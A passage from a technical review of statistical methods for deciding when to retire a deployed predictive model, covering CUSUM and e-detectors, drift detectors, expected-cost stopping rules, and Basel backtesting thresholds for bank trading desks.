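Among all rules with the same average run length, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay. Gary Lorden defined this in 1971 as the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable time, after the least favourable earlier results. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes it as the longest average delay, whatever the data before the change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, credits him with the first such optimality result, which showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any average run length.

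Lorden also found a lower limit on the delay. When false alarms are extremely rare, no rule's worst-case delay can be much below ln(average run length) / I₁, as restated in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023). This formula is unreliable for planning. It gives nearly 22 weeks for the 50/55 detector, more than twice the actual delay, because one false alarm in ten years is not rare enough for the limit to apply to such a small change.

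A rival rule, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds up the evidence for every possible starting date, whereas CUSUM keeps only the strongest. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), this procedure is optimal for average delay when the change comes after a very long time. That may describe a long-serving model better than Lorden's worst case does. (Another branch of the theory starts from a probability distribution for the date of the change, which belongs with the expected-cost rules in the next section.)

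The proofs assume that cases are independent and that the rates before and after the change are known. An operator can estimate the earlier rate from the test set but usually has to guess the later one.

### How the fast detector retires a better model

The 35/55 detector's one-week delay is tempting, but the detector is looking for a departure from 35%, and the incumbent remains the better model until the baseline wins more than half of the discordant cases. If the baseline wins a share p, the score tends to rise whenever

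0.452 × p > 0.368 × (1 − p)

which is true for any p above about 45%. At 45% the incumbent still leads by a full percentage point. The table extends the approximation to other win rates.

| Baseline's share of discordant cases | Incumbent's lead | Average wait, 35/55 detector | Average wait, 50/55 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3 points | 10 years | practically never |
| 42% | 1.6 points | 11 weeks | practically never |
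| 45% | 1 point | 4 weeks | practically never |
| 50% | none | 1.5 weeks | 10 years |
| 52.5% | −0.5 points | 1.1 weeks | 31 weeks |
| 55% | −1 point | 0.9 weeks | 9 weeks |

The score can reach the threshold by chance even when it tends to fall. If an incumbent's lead over the baseline slips from 3 points to 1.6, the 35/55 detector goes off after 11 weeks on average. If the operator then retired the incumbent, the baseline would make over 800 more mistakes a year than the incumbent would have. Moustakides's proof does not support that decision, because it concerns how quickly a rule detects the change it was tuned to, not whether that change justifies retirement.

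An operator can also tune the detector to too large a deficit. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example in which a measure of evidence tuned to a rate of 80% was powerless when the true rate was 55%. A 50/80 CUSUM would do a little better, because the resets stop the losses from accumulating, but it would still need about a year to detect the incumbent's 1-point deficit. The "after" rate should therefore correspond to the smallest deficit worth acting on. The "before" rate should be the point at which the operator is indifferent between the two models, which is 50% if only accuracy matters and lower if the incumbent's extra cost matters too.

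### E-detectors

A threshold calculated for CUSUM is correct only if the statistical model used to calculate it is correct. Shin and colleagues developed *e-detectors*, which guarantee an average run length under much weaker assumptions.

Suppose a new gambler arrives before every discordant case with $1 and bets 10% of their money on the baseline each time. If the baseline is no better than the incumbent, none of these gamblers can expect to gain, so after n cases their combined money averages at most $n. The same is true at any stopping time. If the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches $52,000, the average wait for a false alarm must therefore be at least 52,000 discordant cases. The calculation needs only one number, because the new total is always

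(old total + 1) × 1.1 if the baseline wins, or × 0.9 if the incumbent wins

This is a form of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. CUSUM counts only the richest gambler's money, so it takes longer to reach the same threshold. In the running example, the combined total takes about 10 weeks at worst to detect a 1-point deficit, and CUSUM takes about 20. Shin and colleagues recommend the combined total when the operator can't calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM. With the guarantee, detection takes only about a week longer than with the calibrated 50/55 detector.

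E-detectors also limit early false alarms. Ramdas shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first t cases is at most t divided by the threshold. In this example, the chance is at most 10% in the first year, which rules out behaviour like that of the coin-tossing rule.

Shin and colleagues tested the method on the wins and losses of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed the team won at most 49% of its games before any change, looked for a rise to at least 51%, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons. The detector raised no alarm in four poor seasons, then raised one during 2014–15, after LeBron James rejoined the team. When they used points margins instead, the detector based on the combined total raised an alarm in March 2015, while the one based on the richest gambler's money did not do so until February 2016.

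The win rate may vary from game to game, but the guarantee holds only if its value in each game, given everything before that game, never exceeds the stated limit. This is close to the strong null that Choe and Ramdas warned about. A run of similar cases that suit the baseline, such as the 50 transactions from one merchant, can therefore raise an alarm even though the incumbent is better overall.

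### Detecting a change without knowing the old rate

The 50/55 detector and its e-detector version both need a stated "before" rate. Shekhar and Ramdas avoid this by using two confidence sequences, one running forward from the first case and one running backward from the latest. The operator recomputes the backward sequence each time a case arrives. If nothing has changed, both sequences should contain the true value, so the method raises an alarm when they no longer overlap. If each sequence has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2.

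In the plotted trial, the average of a noisy measurement rises by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the alarm comes 464 observations later. The change in the running example is almost the same size. If the operator scores each discordant case +1 when the baseline wins and −1 when the incumbent wins, the average rises from −0.3 to +0.1, with a standard deviation close to 1. A delay of 464 discordant cases is more than four and a half weeks, compared with about one week for the 35/55 CUSUM, although the two methods may have different false-alarm rates. Smaller changes take much longer to detect, because the delay grows with the inverse square of the change.

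This method can also retire an incumbent that is still ahead, because the two sequences will separate if the baseline's share rises from 35% to 45%. An operator can prevent this by ignoring the forward sequence and acting only when the backward sequence lies entirely above zero, which means the baseline has been ahead over some recent period. Shekhar and Ramdas propose a similar one-sided version for detecting increases in a model's loss.

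In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) likewise assume that both the old and new distributions are unknown. Their method tests every candidate for the old distribution and raises an alarm only when the data contradict all of them. They prove that its delay is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare.

### Changes large enough to matter

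Heinrichs proposed ignoring declines within a tolerance and built a monitoring method around that idea. The method fits a smooth curve to a model's measured quality and raises an alarm when the curve differs from a target by more than the tolerance plus an allowance for noise. The allowance accounts for repeated checks and for errors that are correlated over time.

This can become a test for retirement if the operator tracks the incumbent's lead over the baseline instead of its accuracy. If the target and tolerance are both 3 points, an alarm means that the lead has fallen below zero or, less plausibly, risen above 6 points.

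In Heinrichs's simulations of a model whose quality never changed, a repeated t-test with no correction raised a false alarm in about 80% of runs. His main method and two CUSUM methods stayed below the 5% limit. He found CUSUM most suitable when the tolerance is zero, but the versions he tested can't handle any other tolerance. His method needs a fixed end date, which is its main limitation here. A version without one would have to become less sensitive over time, so for an open-ended deployment a CUSUM with a well-chosen "before" rate looks simpler.

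### Standard drift detectors and PITMonitor

Many operators will use a detector from a software library instead of building one. Three common choices are:

- **ADWIN** keeps a window of recent data and checks whether its older and newer parts have different averages. If they do, it discards the older part.
- **DDM** tracks a model's error rate and raises an alarm when the rate rises several standard deviations above its lowest level so far.
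- **Page-Hinkley**, a relative of CUSUM, adds up how far each observation lies above the running average, less a small allowance.

ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley have weak guarantees. According to *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026), ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm within one window but not over the whole stream, and DDM's thresholds are rules of thumb. Page-Hinkley's false-alarm rate depends entirely on whether its settings suit the data.

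Farran developed an alternative, PITMonitor, which checks a model's stated probabilities. For each case, it calculates the probability the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the model's calibration is stable, each new value is equally likely to take any rank among the past values, and PITMonitor bets that this is no longer true. Like the weekly bets with shrinking shares, it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

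He compared it with the detectors in a popular library, all on default settings, using 10,000 artificial data streams. Each stream had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. The change was either abrupt or gradual, or it started in part of the data and spread in three steps. The table gives the share of streams with a correct detection and the average detection delay, measured in observations.

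| Detector | False alarm before the change | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Spreading change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 | 0.4%, 6 | 0.4%, 70 |

ADWIN had the fewest false alarms and the most correct detections, despite its weaker guarantee. Of these four detectors, only Page-Hinkley had shorter delays, but they were measured on the 0.4% of streams in which it had not already raised a false alarm. Page-Hinkley's result mainly shows that its default settings did not suit these data. At the same false-alarm rate, an operator using ADWIN on 1,000 cases a week would see a false alarm about every five years. That is acceptable for most purposes, but only a test on the operator's own data could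 confirm the rate. The delays do not apply to the running example, where the change is much harder to detect.

PITMonitor has further weaknesses as a guide to retirement. It raises an alarm if calibration improves, and it doesn't detect a model whose probabilities have been wrong in the same way since launch. It may also miss a late change entirely. Farran warns that after a long stable period, evidence of a change builds slowly, while the new values gradually blend into the history that PITMonitor compares them with.

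### When a change is not a reason to retire

The main objection to changepoint detection is that a change is neither sufficient nor necessary for retirement. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a change that did not justify retirement. This hospital study monitored an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. Its detectors learn from the incoming notes what may have changed and bet on it, comparing each new note with a reference set of only 30 older ones.

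The detectors were tested on notes from the 60 days before and after a known software update in the rheumatology department. The adaptive detectors picked up the update much faster than those with a fixed measure. After the update, clinicians made fewer edits to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary material, and many rheumatologists said the notes had improved. An operator who retired the scribe in response to the alarm would have done so just after it improved.

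Defenders of changepoint detection reply that an alarm can prompt a direct comparison with the baseline instead of retiring the system. This is a good reply, and it can also save money, because the operator doesn't have to run the baseline until an alarm sounds. In the running example, a CUSUM on the incumbent's own accuracy, tuned to a fall from 88% to 84% with one false alarm in ten years, reacts in about a week. The operator then starts shadow scoring and collects 6,200 new cases, which takes just over six weeks and brings the total to a little over seven. The 50/55 detector takes nine weeks and needs shadow scoring throughout. However, the comparison has only 80% power, so one time in five it would miss the deficit and the operator would have to try again.

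If harder cases have reduced both models' performance equally, the incumbent still leads by 3 points and will almost certainly stay in use after the comparison. The false alarm then leads to six weeks of shadow scoring, but not to the retirement of a good model.

The operator needs to retune the detector after each comparison that leaves the incumbent in place. Suppose the incumbent's accuracy settles at 85%, level with the baseline. A detector still set for 88% will raise another alarm within two weeks on average, and each alarm leads to a new comparison with a 5% chance of a false retirement. Over a year, the chance of a false retirement rises to nearly 30%. The operator could reset the detector to 85%, or keep scoring the baseline and switch to the 50/55 detector.

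A change alarm won't prompt a comparison with the baseline if the deployed system's performance has not changed. Yet the system may never have been better than the baseline, as may be true of the Epic Deterioration Index and the simpler NEWS score, or of any system that won its original comparison by luck. The system may also fall behind because the operator finds a better baseline or because its running costs rise. Operators who rely on change alarms should therefore schedule a comparison soon after launch, and another whenever the baseline or the costs change.

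## Acting on expected cost instead of error rates

All the rules so far require the operator to choose an error rate, such as 5% for a test or one false alarm in ten years for a CUSUM. Decision theorists argue that the costs of each mistake should determine that number, and that the operator should take the action with the lowest *expected loss*, the average of its possible losses weighted by their probabilities. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) contrasts this approach with a control chart, which triggers retraining when a model's errors are unusual for a stable process. An expected-cost rule triggers retraining when keeping a stale model is expected to cost more than intervening.

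### Why 5% has no special standing

Medical trials usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) criticises this convention because the theory of testing gives no reason for either figure and ignores how much harm each mistake does. Standard tests also compare only two treatments, whereas an operator may be choosing between keeping, recalibrating, retraining and retiring a model. An expected-cost rule can compare any number of options, and Sadeghian and colleagues give each of their responses its own cost.

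A 5% limit on false retirements implies a ratio between the cost of a false retirement and the cost of a miss, and that ratio changes with the amount of data. Suppose the incumbent is equally likely beforehand to be exactly as accurate as the baseline or 1 point worse. With 6,200 cases, a result right at the 5% threshold is 2.7 times as likely if the incumbent is worse, so an operator who uses that threshold is acting as if a false retirement cost 2.7 times as much as a miss. With 26,000 cases, a result at the threshold is about 100 times as likely if the models are equally accurate, so the operator is acting as if a miss cost about 100 times as much as a false retirement.

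### The 75% rule

Suppose there are only two possibilities in the running example: the incumbent still leads by 3 points, or it has fallen 1 point behind. Keeping a worse incumbent costs 10 extra errors a week, and retiring a better one costs 30. If p is the probability that the incumbent is worse, given all the evidence, retiring it has the lower expected loss when

10 × p > 30 × (1 − p)

which is true for any p above 30/40, or 75%. Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, gives the general form for retraining: the cost of acting needlessly, divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of failing to act. Manski derives a similar threshold for doctors choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively.

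The 75% is the probability, given the data, that the incumbent is worse. It is not a looser version of a 95% confidence level, because a 5% error limit applies to the probability of an alarm when the models are equally good.

The full loss also includes running costs and the cost of switching. In the earlier example, the incumbent cost an extra $1,000 a week to run and each error cost $100, so retiring the incumbent saves the equivalent of 10 errors a week. The operator should therefore retire it when 10p + 10 exceeds 30(1 − p), which lowers the threshold to 50%. This adjustment is the 1-point margin in another form. If switching also costs $26,000 for integration, testing and staff training, that is equivalent to 260 errors, or 5 a week if the baseline stays in use for a year.

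| Running-cost saving | Switching cost | Retire when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75% |
| $1,000 a week | None | 50% |
| None | $26,000, spread over a year | 87.5% |
| $1,000 a week | $26,000, spread over a year | 62.5% |
| $1,000 a week | $26,000, spread over six months | 75% |

If there is no saving and the system has only six months left, retirement can do little better than break even, even if the incumbent is certainly worse, because avoiding 10 errors a week for 26 weeks only just covers the cost of switching.

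### The selection test as a prior

To calculate p, the operator needs a *prior*, which is the probability assigned before seeing the new data. Bayes' rule then updates it using that data. The obvious source for the prior is the test that selected the incumbent. The 75% rule allows for only two possible leads, but the calculation is just as simple for a range of leads. Because the loss is proportional to the size of the gap, only the average of the possible leads, weighted by probability, matters. The operator should retire the incumbent when that average falls below the required lead.

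Suppose the selection test used 1,000 cases and measured a 3-point lead for the incumbent, with a standard error of 1 point. If nothing could have changed since, the test counts as one more week of data. After one week in which the incumbent trails by 1 point, its estimated lead is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point. After three such weeks, the estimate is zero. If the selection test had used 4,000 cases and measured the same lead, reaching zero would take twelve weeks.

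A bigger test four years ago seems a poor reason to keep a failing model in use for longer today. The mistake is to treat the old result as current. If the operator thinks the lead could have drifted in either direction since selection, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the variance of the prior rises from 1 to 1 + 4 = 5, and the old test gets only a fifth of the weight of one week's data. One bad week then moves the estimated lead to −0.33 points.

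A prior can also correct for luck in the winning candidate's measured lead. Suppose that in similar projects the true leads of complex models averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A measured lead of 3 points then shrinks to 2.4. If that description of similar projects is right, the team needs no further correction for the number of versions it tried.

### What another week of data is worth

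The operator could also wait a week and decide with more evidence. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily they can reverse the decision. If switching is free and both models keep scoring every case, the operator gets the same data whichever model's scores they act on. Waiting then has no value, and the operator should use the model that looks better now.

Suppose a retirement can't be reversed for a year. Under the two possibilities behind the 75% rule, retiring the incumbent now risks 1,560 extra errors (30 a week for 52 weeks) if it is still better, while waiting a week risks 10 if it is worse. A typical week's data leaves little doubt about which possibility is true. Allowing for the small chance that the data point to the wrong one, the operator should wait unless p is above about 99%.

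An expected-cost rule can therefore require a lot of evidence before an irreversible step. Here the stricter threshold adds little delay, because about three more days of typical data raise p from 75% to 99%.

Waiting is also valuable when the evidence is weaker. For the operator whose estimate was −0.33 points after one bad week, keeping the incumbent for another week adds about 3 errors on average. The extra data allow a better decision, which avoids about 1.1 errors a week on average, or nearly 60 over the rest of the year.

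Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, found a similar effect in credit scoring. They studied a lender deciding whether to adopt a new model (the challenger) that uses extra data sources, discard it, or keep collecting data. Rules based only on the latest estimate sometimes discarded a good challenger because early estimates were noisy. A rule that projected the challenger's improvement did almost as well as perfect foresight. Only the lesson about noise applies to retirement, because their challenger improves with more training data and a fixed points score does not.

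### Shiryaev's stopping problem

Albert Shiryaev solved a version of this problem in the early 1960s, for a process that changes once at an unknown time. The operator incurs a penalty for every week of delay after the change, and a fixed penalty for raising the alarm before it. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) states the trade-off compactly in terms of p, the probability that the change has happened. The expected penalty is proportional to p for waiting and equal to 1 − p for stopping.

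Shiryaev assumed that the change is equally likely to arrive in any period, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Call that chance ρ. As Veeravalli and Banerjee describe it, each update has two steps:

1. Add the chance that the change has just happened: p becomes p + (1 − p)ρ.
2. Multiply the odds, p/(1 − p), by the probability of the new data after a change divided by their probability before it.

Suppose ρ is 1% a week, or one failure every two years on average, and the operator starts certain that the incumbent is sound. The first step raises p to 1%. If the baseline then wins 45 of the week's 100 discordant cases, p stays at about 1%. If it wins 50, p rises to 41%, and if it wins 55, p rises to 98%.

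Shiryaev proved that the best possible rule is to stop the first time p reaches a fixed threshold. The proof compares the expected cost of stopping now with that of waiting one period and acting optimally from then on. Once p is high enough, stopping has the lower expected cost. The threshold usually has to be found by computer. With a threshold of 95%, at most 5% of alarms are false, which none of the earlier tests guarantees. This holds only if the assumed failure rate and the probabilities before and after the change are correct.

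### Separate thresholds for retirement and reinstatement

Shiryaev's problem ends at the alarm, but a retired incumbent can be reinstated, for example after a supplier repairs a data feed. If switching were free, the same threshold could govern both retirement and reinstatement. When switching costs money, a single threshold leads the operator to pay repeatedly for switches caused mostly by noise. If two models are equally accurate and the operator always uses whichever has done better over the past four weeks, the leader changes about 12 times a year. At $5,000 a switch, that wastes about $60,000 a year.

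Let K be the cost of one switch, measured in errors, and suppose that another week of data would settle which model is better. An operator who switches now and turns out to be wrong pays for a week of extra errors and for two switches. Comparing that with waiting a week gives two thresholds:

retire when p > (30 + 2K) / (40 + 2K)

reinstate when p < 30 / (40 + 2K)

| Cost of one switch | Retire above | Reinstate below |
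|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 75% |
| $1,000 (10 errors) | 83% | 50% |
| $5,000 (50 errors) | 93% | 21% |
| $26,000 (260 errors) | 98% | 5% |

Between the two thresholds, the operator keeps the current model. These figures hold only if the better model stays better for long enough for the savings to cover the cost of switching.

In *Two switching multiple disorder problems for Brownian motions*, Gapeev (2010) solved a more general problem in which a process moves back and forth between two states at random times. He penalized each false alarm instead of each switch, and the best rule again has two separate thresholds.

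The operator can only detect a recovery by continuing to score the retired system, which means paying for its computing and maintenance. Keeping reinstatement possible therefore gives up much of the saving that helped to justify retiring the system.

### Forecasting the cost of keeping a model

The calculations so far assume that the gap between the models stays fixed after the change. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) instead forecast how performance will develop. Their total cost is the number of retrainings multiplied by the cost of each, plus the sum of the error rates over all periods. They express the cost of one retraining as a fraction of the cost of getting every case in one period wrong.

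The method fits a simple regression to the past error rates of models trained at different times. The inputs include when each model was trained, how old it was when tested and how much the data had shifted. The regression gives a range of likely error rates for the current model and for future models. The method then calculates the 95th percentile of total future cost for retraining and for keeping the current model, and chooses the option with the lower value. Using a high percentile instead of the average makes the rule cautious when forecasts are uncertain.

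Regol and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets and five real ones, which covered electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, video-game critics and wildlife photographs. They compared it with three drift detectors, each at two sensitivity settings, and three versions of CARA, a cost-aware method from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023). The table gives results for electricity prices, where one retraining was counted as equal to either 0.1 or 0.9 of a period's worth of errors.

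| Rule | Retrainings when cheap | Total cost when cheap | Retrainings when expensive | Total cost when expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regol and colleagues | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA, standard version | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN, 5% setting | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both retraining costs because its rule does not include cost. The forecasting method adjusted to the cost, but when the cost was low it still retrained less than half as often as a method with perfect foresight would have.

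The method had the lowest average cost across a range of retraining costs on six of the seven datasets, while CARA's was slightly lower on flight delays. The method's advantage over the next-best method was 18% on wildlife photographs and 5% on electricity prices, but about 0.1% on fake reviews. These results are good evidence that a rule should take costs into account, but weaker evidence for this particular forecaster.

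### Updating as a portfolio choice

Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, use ideas from investment theory. They study researchers who use a model's predictions to estimate another quantity, such as how electricity demand responds to price. The researchers can keep the model, recalibrate it with a few new labelled cases, or refit it from scratch.

Hoffman and colleagues score retaining, recalibrating and refitting a model by expected squared error, plus penalties for *risk* and *ambiguity*. Risk is ordinary sampling noise. Ambiguity is uncertainty about how far the model has decayed, and it counts against recalibration because nobody knows beforehand how well the correction will work. In their simulation, the average squared error was 0.133 for retaining, 0.092 for recalibrating and 0.073 for refitting. Their default settings still favoured recalibrating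 because the results of refitting varied more.

The main test used electricity data from New South Wales, which joined its grid to Victoria's in 1997. The rule recommended recalibrating before the change and refitting afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues then used all three options to estimate an imaginary data centre's electricity bill for one month, which came to $33.3 million. The errors totalled $1.26 million with the old model, $0.84 million after recalibrating and $0.41 million after refitting. The rule picked the best option, but the test covered only one abrupt change over one month.

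Hoffman and colleagues also applied the method to Google Flu Trends, using assumed costs. With data up to mid-2008, the method favoured not refitting the model at almost every level of aversion to risk and ambiguity. By mid-2009 the results were evenly split, and by mid-2011 nearly all favoured refitting. They conclude that Google should have refitted the model in 2008 or 2009, and certainly before 2011. However, they treat the model as unchanged after 2009, although Google updated it twice more. The method's only options are to retain, recalibrate or refit a model, so it could not have recommended the simpler rule of repeating the latest official figure, which beat Google's model.

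Both methods decide whether to update a model, and neither paper tests its method for retirement decisions. To adapt the method of Regol and colleagues, the operator would replace the forecast for a newly trained model with one for the baseline. The baseline forecast should be easier to make, because shadow scoring directly records the baseline's errors. The portfolio method would need a fourth option, switching to the baseline. It also assumes that a refitted model will be as accurate as the original was, which is doubtful if the cases have become harder.

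### If the costs are guesses

Few organisations know what a wrong decision costs them. *When to Retrain* (2026) argues that theories of cost-aware retraining tend to assume abstract costs and ignore the time it takes to train and deploy a replacement, during which the old model keeps making mistakes. This delay matters less for retirement, because a shadow-scored baseline is already running.

A wrong guess about costs may also do less damage than it seems. If a false retirement is six times as costly as a week's delay instead of three times, the threshold for retirement rises from 75% to 86%. That delays retirement by about half a day when the operator has to tell a 3-point lead from a 1-point deficit, but by nearly ten days when the operator has to tell a 1-point deficit from no gap, because each case is then much weaker evidence.

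Regol and colleagues tested their method with the wrong cost ratio on one dataset, and the total cost rose by more than 1% only when the ratio was far off. But on that dataset, which covers video-game critics, even the worst detector cost only 12% more than perfect foresight, so a wrong ratio could not raise the cost much. An operator who picks a 5% error limit instead is also guessing at the costs, but implicitly.

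### If people disagree about the prior

The team that built the incumbent may insist it is probably fine, and a strong enough prior can keep any model in service. Drug regulators face the same problem with sponsors. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 lets sponsors base success on the probability of a benefit or on a weighing of costs, as well as on error rates. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, says sponsors must justify their priors and assess the design's performance beforehand, often by simulation. An operator can likewise simulate how often the rule would retire a sound incumbent.

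The prior for the date of failure matters less than the prior for the lead. Halving the assumed failure rate has roughly the same effect as doubling the cost ratio, so it adds between half a day and ten days. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that Shiryaev's rule turns into the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which needs no prior, as the prior becomes less and less informative. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) describes the Bayesian version as mostly of interest for the prior-free rules it leads to.

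An operator can also decide without a prior by considering *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best available choice. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that people can make coherent decisions without first accepting one of several theories that fit the data. One way is to choose the rule with the smallest worst-case expected regret. If only accuracy matters and the gap is stable, that rule is to use whichever model did better in the comparison. With six weeks of data, its worst-case expected regret is about 0.7 errors a week, compared with 3.4 for a test at the 5% level that favours the incumbent.

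### If the model of drift is wrong

This objection is harder to answer. An operator who assumes the model is either 3 points ahead of the baseline or 1 point behind can retire a model that is still ahead, as the 35/55 detector did. If the lead shrinks to 0.4 points, the operator's probability of a deficit rises from 1% to 96% after three typical weeks. Allowing for a range of leads fixes this error, but real models can also fail gradually or recover without help. Unlike an expected-cost rule, an anytime-valid test limits false retirements without assuming anything about when or how a model will fail.

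A reasonable compromise is to use the costs to tune a simpler detector. Katz's simulations give some support for this. He tested retraining rules on a small regression model under sudden and gradual changes, with 72 combinations of settings, and tuned each rule to minimise total cost. One rule estimated the expected loss from waiting and retrained when that loss exceeded the cost of retraining, as decision theory recommends. On average it cost 16% more than a cost-tuned CUSUM and beat it in only 6 of the 72 combinations. A simpler rule retrained when the deployed model fell a set amount behind a continuously updated copy. It cost 2.5% less than the CUSUM, but that advantage disappeared when retraining was very cheap. For an operator who can estimate the costs but doesn't trust any model of drift, a CUSUM with its threshold chosen by simulated cost looks like the safer choice.

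## Fixed thresholds and judgement in banks, hospitals and technology companies

A CUSUM tuned by simulated cost still needs someone to run and defend the simulations. Many practitioners prefer a rule that any manager can check by counting. They set a threshold in advance, leave a middle zone in which people weigh the evidence, and keep a simpler system ready to take over. The most detailed example comes from banking.

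### How a trading desk loses its model

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses on their trading. A bank can calculate the amount with a *standardised approach*, a formula set by regulators, or with its own internal model, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose. The Bank of England describes the standardised approach as simpler but typically requiring more capital. Only some internal models use AI, but they are relevant because regulators have set numerical thresholds for when a bank must switch from a complex model to a simple one.

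The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, applies two tests to each trading desk. The first checks the model's *value at risk*, a loss that the desk should exceed on only one day in 100 at the 99% level and one day in 40 at the 97.5% level. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. Over a year of 250 trading days, an accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions at the 99% level and about 6 at the 97.5% level. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level within 12 months, the bank must use the standardised approach for all of that desk's positions.

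The bank counts exceptions using the desk's actual losses, then again using the losses the desk would have made by holding the previous day's positions unchanged, and applies the higher count. If the profit figure or the risk figure is missing, the day counts as an exception. Other operators could copy this rule for missing data, because it gives the team that runs a model a reason to keep its outcome data complete.

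The second test, called *profit and loss attribution*, checks whether the risk model leaves out anything important. For each of the last 250 trading days, the bank compares the profit or loss that the risk model calculates with the figure from the desk's own pricing systems, again with positions held unchanged. It uses two measures:

- **Spearman correlation** ranks the days from worst to best under each set of figures and measures how well the rankings agree. A value of 1 means that they agree perfectly.
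- **The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic** is the largest gap between the two distributions. If 30% of the model's figures but 43% of the desk's were below −$1 million, the gap at that point would be 0.13.

| Zone | Correlation | KS statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk keeps its model |
| Amber | neither green nor red | neither green nor red | The desk keeps its model but the bank holds extra capital |
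| Red | below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk moves to the standardised approach |

A desk that has lost its model can return to it only after reaching the green zone and keeping its exceptions within the limits for the past 12 months. A desk that left with a correlation of 0.69 therefore can't return at 0.71. This gap stops a desk from switching back and forth because of noise, as do the separate thresholds for retirement and reinstatement under expected-cost rules.

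Both tests check only whether the internal model performs as the bank said it would, and do not compare it with the standardised approach. That is reasonable in banking because the fallback usually requires more capital, so a false retirement costs the bank money but seldom makes it less safe. The baseline in the running example is not conservative in this way, so a false retirement leads to more wrong decisions.

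### Why one threshold is not enough

The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* calculates how often models of different quality would produce each number of exceptions. The calculation is for a model of the whole bank, but the arithmetic is the same for a desk. This table groups the results into the Committee's three zones and adds the desk limit at the 99% level. "Coverage", the share of days on which the loss stays within the value at risk, should be 99%.

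| True coverage | Green: 0–4 exceptions | Amber: 5–9 | Red: 10 or more | Over the desk limit: 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% | 4.0% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% | 20.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 48.2% |

No single threshold works well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject an accurate model 10.8% of the time and still accept a model with 98% coverage 43.9% of the time. If they waited for ten exceptions, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but they would accept one with 97% coverage 77.9% of the time. The Committee therefore used three zones instead of a single threshold for the bank-wide model.

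The model's zone affects how much capital the bank must hold. In the green zone, the bank multiplies its model's capital figure by 1.5. The multiplier rises in steps from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also ban the model. A model with doubtful results therefore becomes more expensive to use before anyone decides whether to retire it. An operator outside banking could do something similar by having staff check more of the incumbent's decisions while its results are in the middle zone.

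The desk limit of 12 exceptions at the 99% level strongly favours the model. An accurate model would exceed it in only about one year in 500,000. A model with 95% coverage instead of 99% produces five times as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays within the limit in 51.8% of years. If daily results follow a normal distribution, such a model understates the desk's risk by about 29%, and it would exceed the other limit, 30 exceptions at the 97.5% level, in only about 1% of years.

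The 12-month window also makes detection slow. Suppose a model's coverage suddenly falls from 99% to 95%. The average count in the window starts at 2.5 and rises as bad months replace good ones. It reaches 5 after about three months, 10 after about nine, and levels off after a full year at 12.5, just below the 13 needed to remove the desk's model.

These figures assume that exceptions are independent, but in a market crisis they cluster, and an accurate model can then break the limit much more often than one year in 500,000. In extraordinary circumstances, if a crisis or a lasting market shift causes many banks' models to fail at once, the standard lets supervisors allow desks to keep their models while the banks update them. The figures also apply to a single check. Supervisors count bank-wide exceptions every quarter, so an accurate model's chance of entering the amber zone at some point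 in a year is higher than 10.8%.

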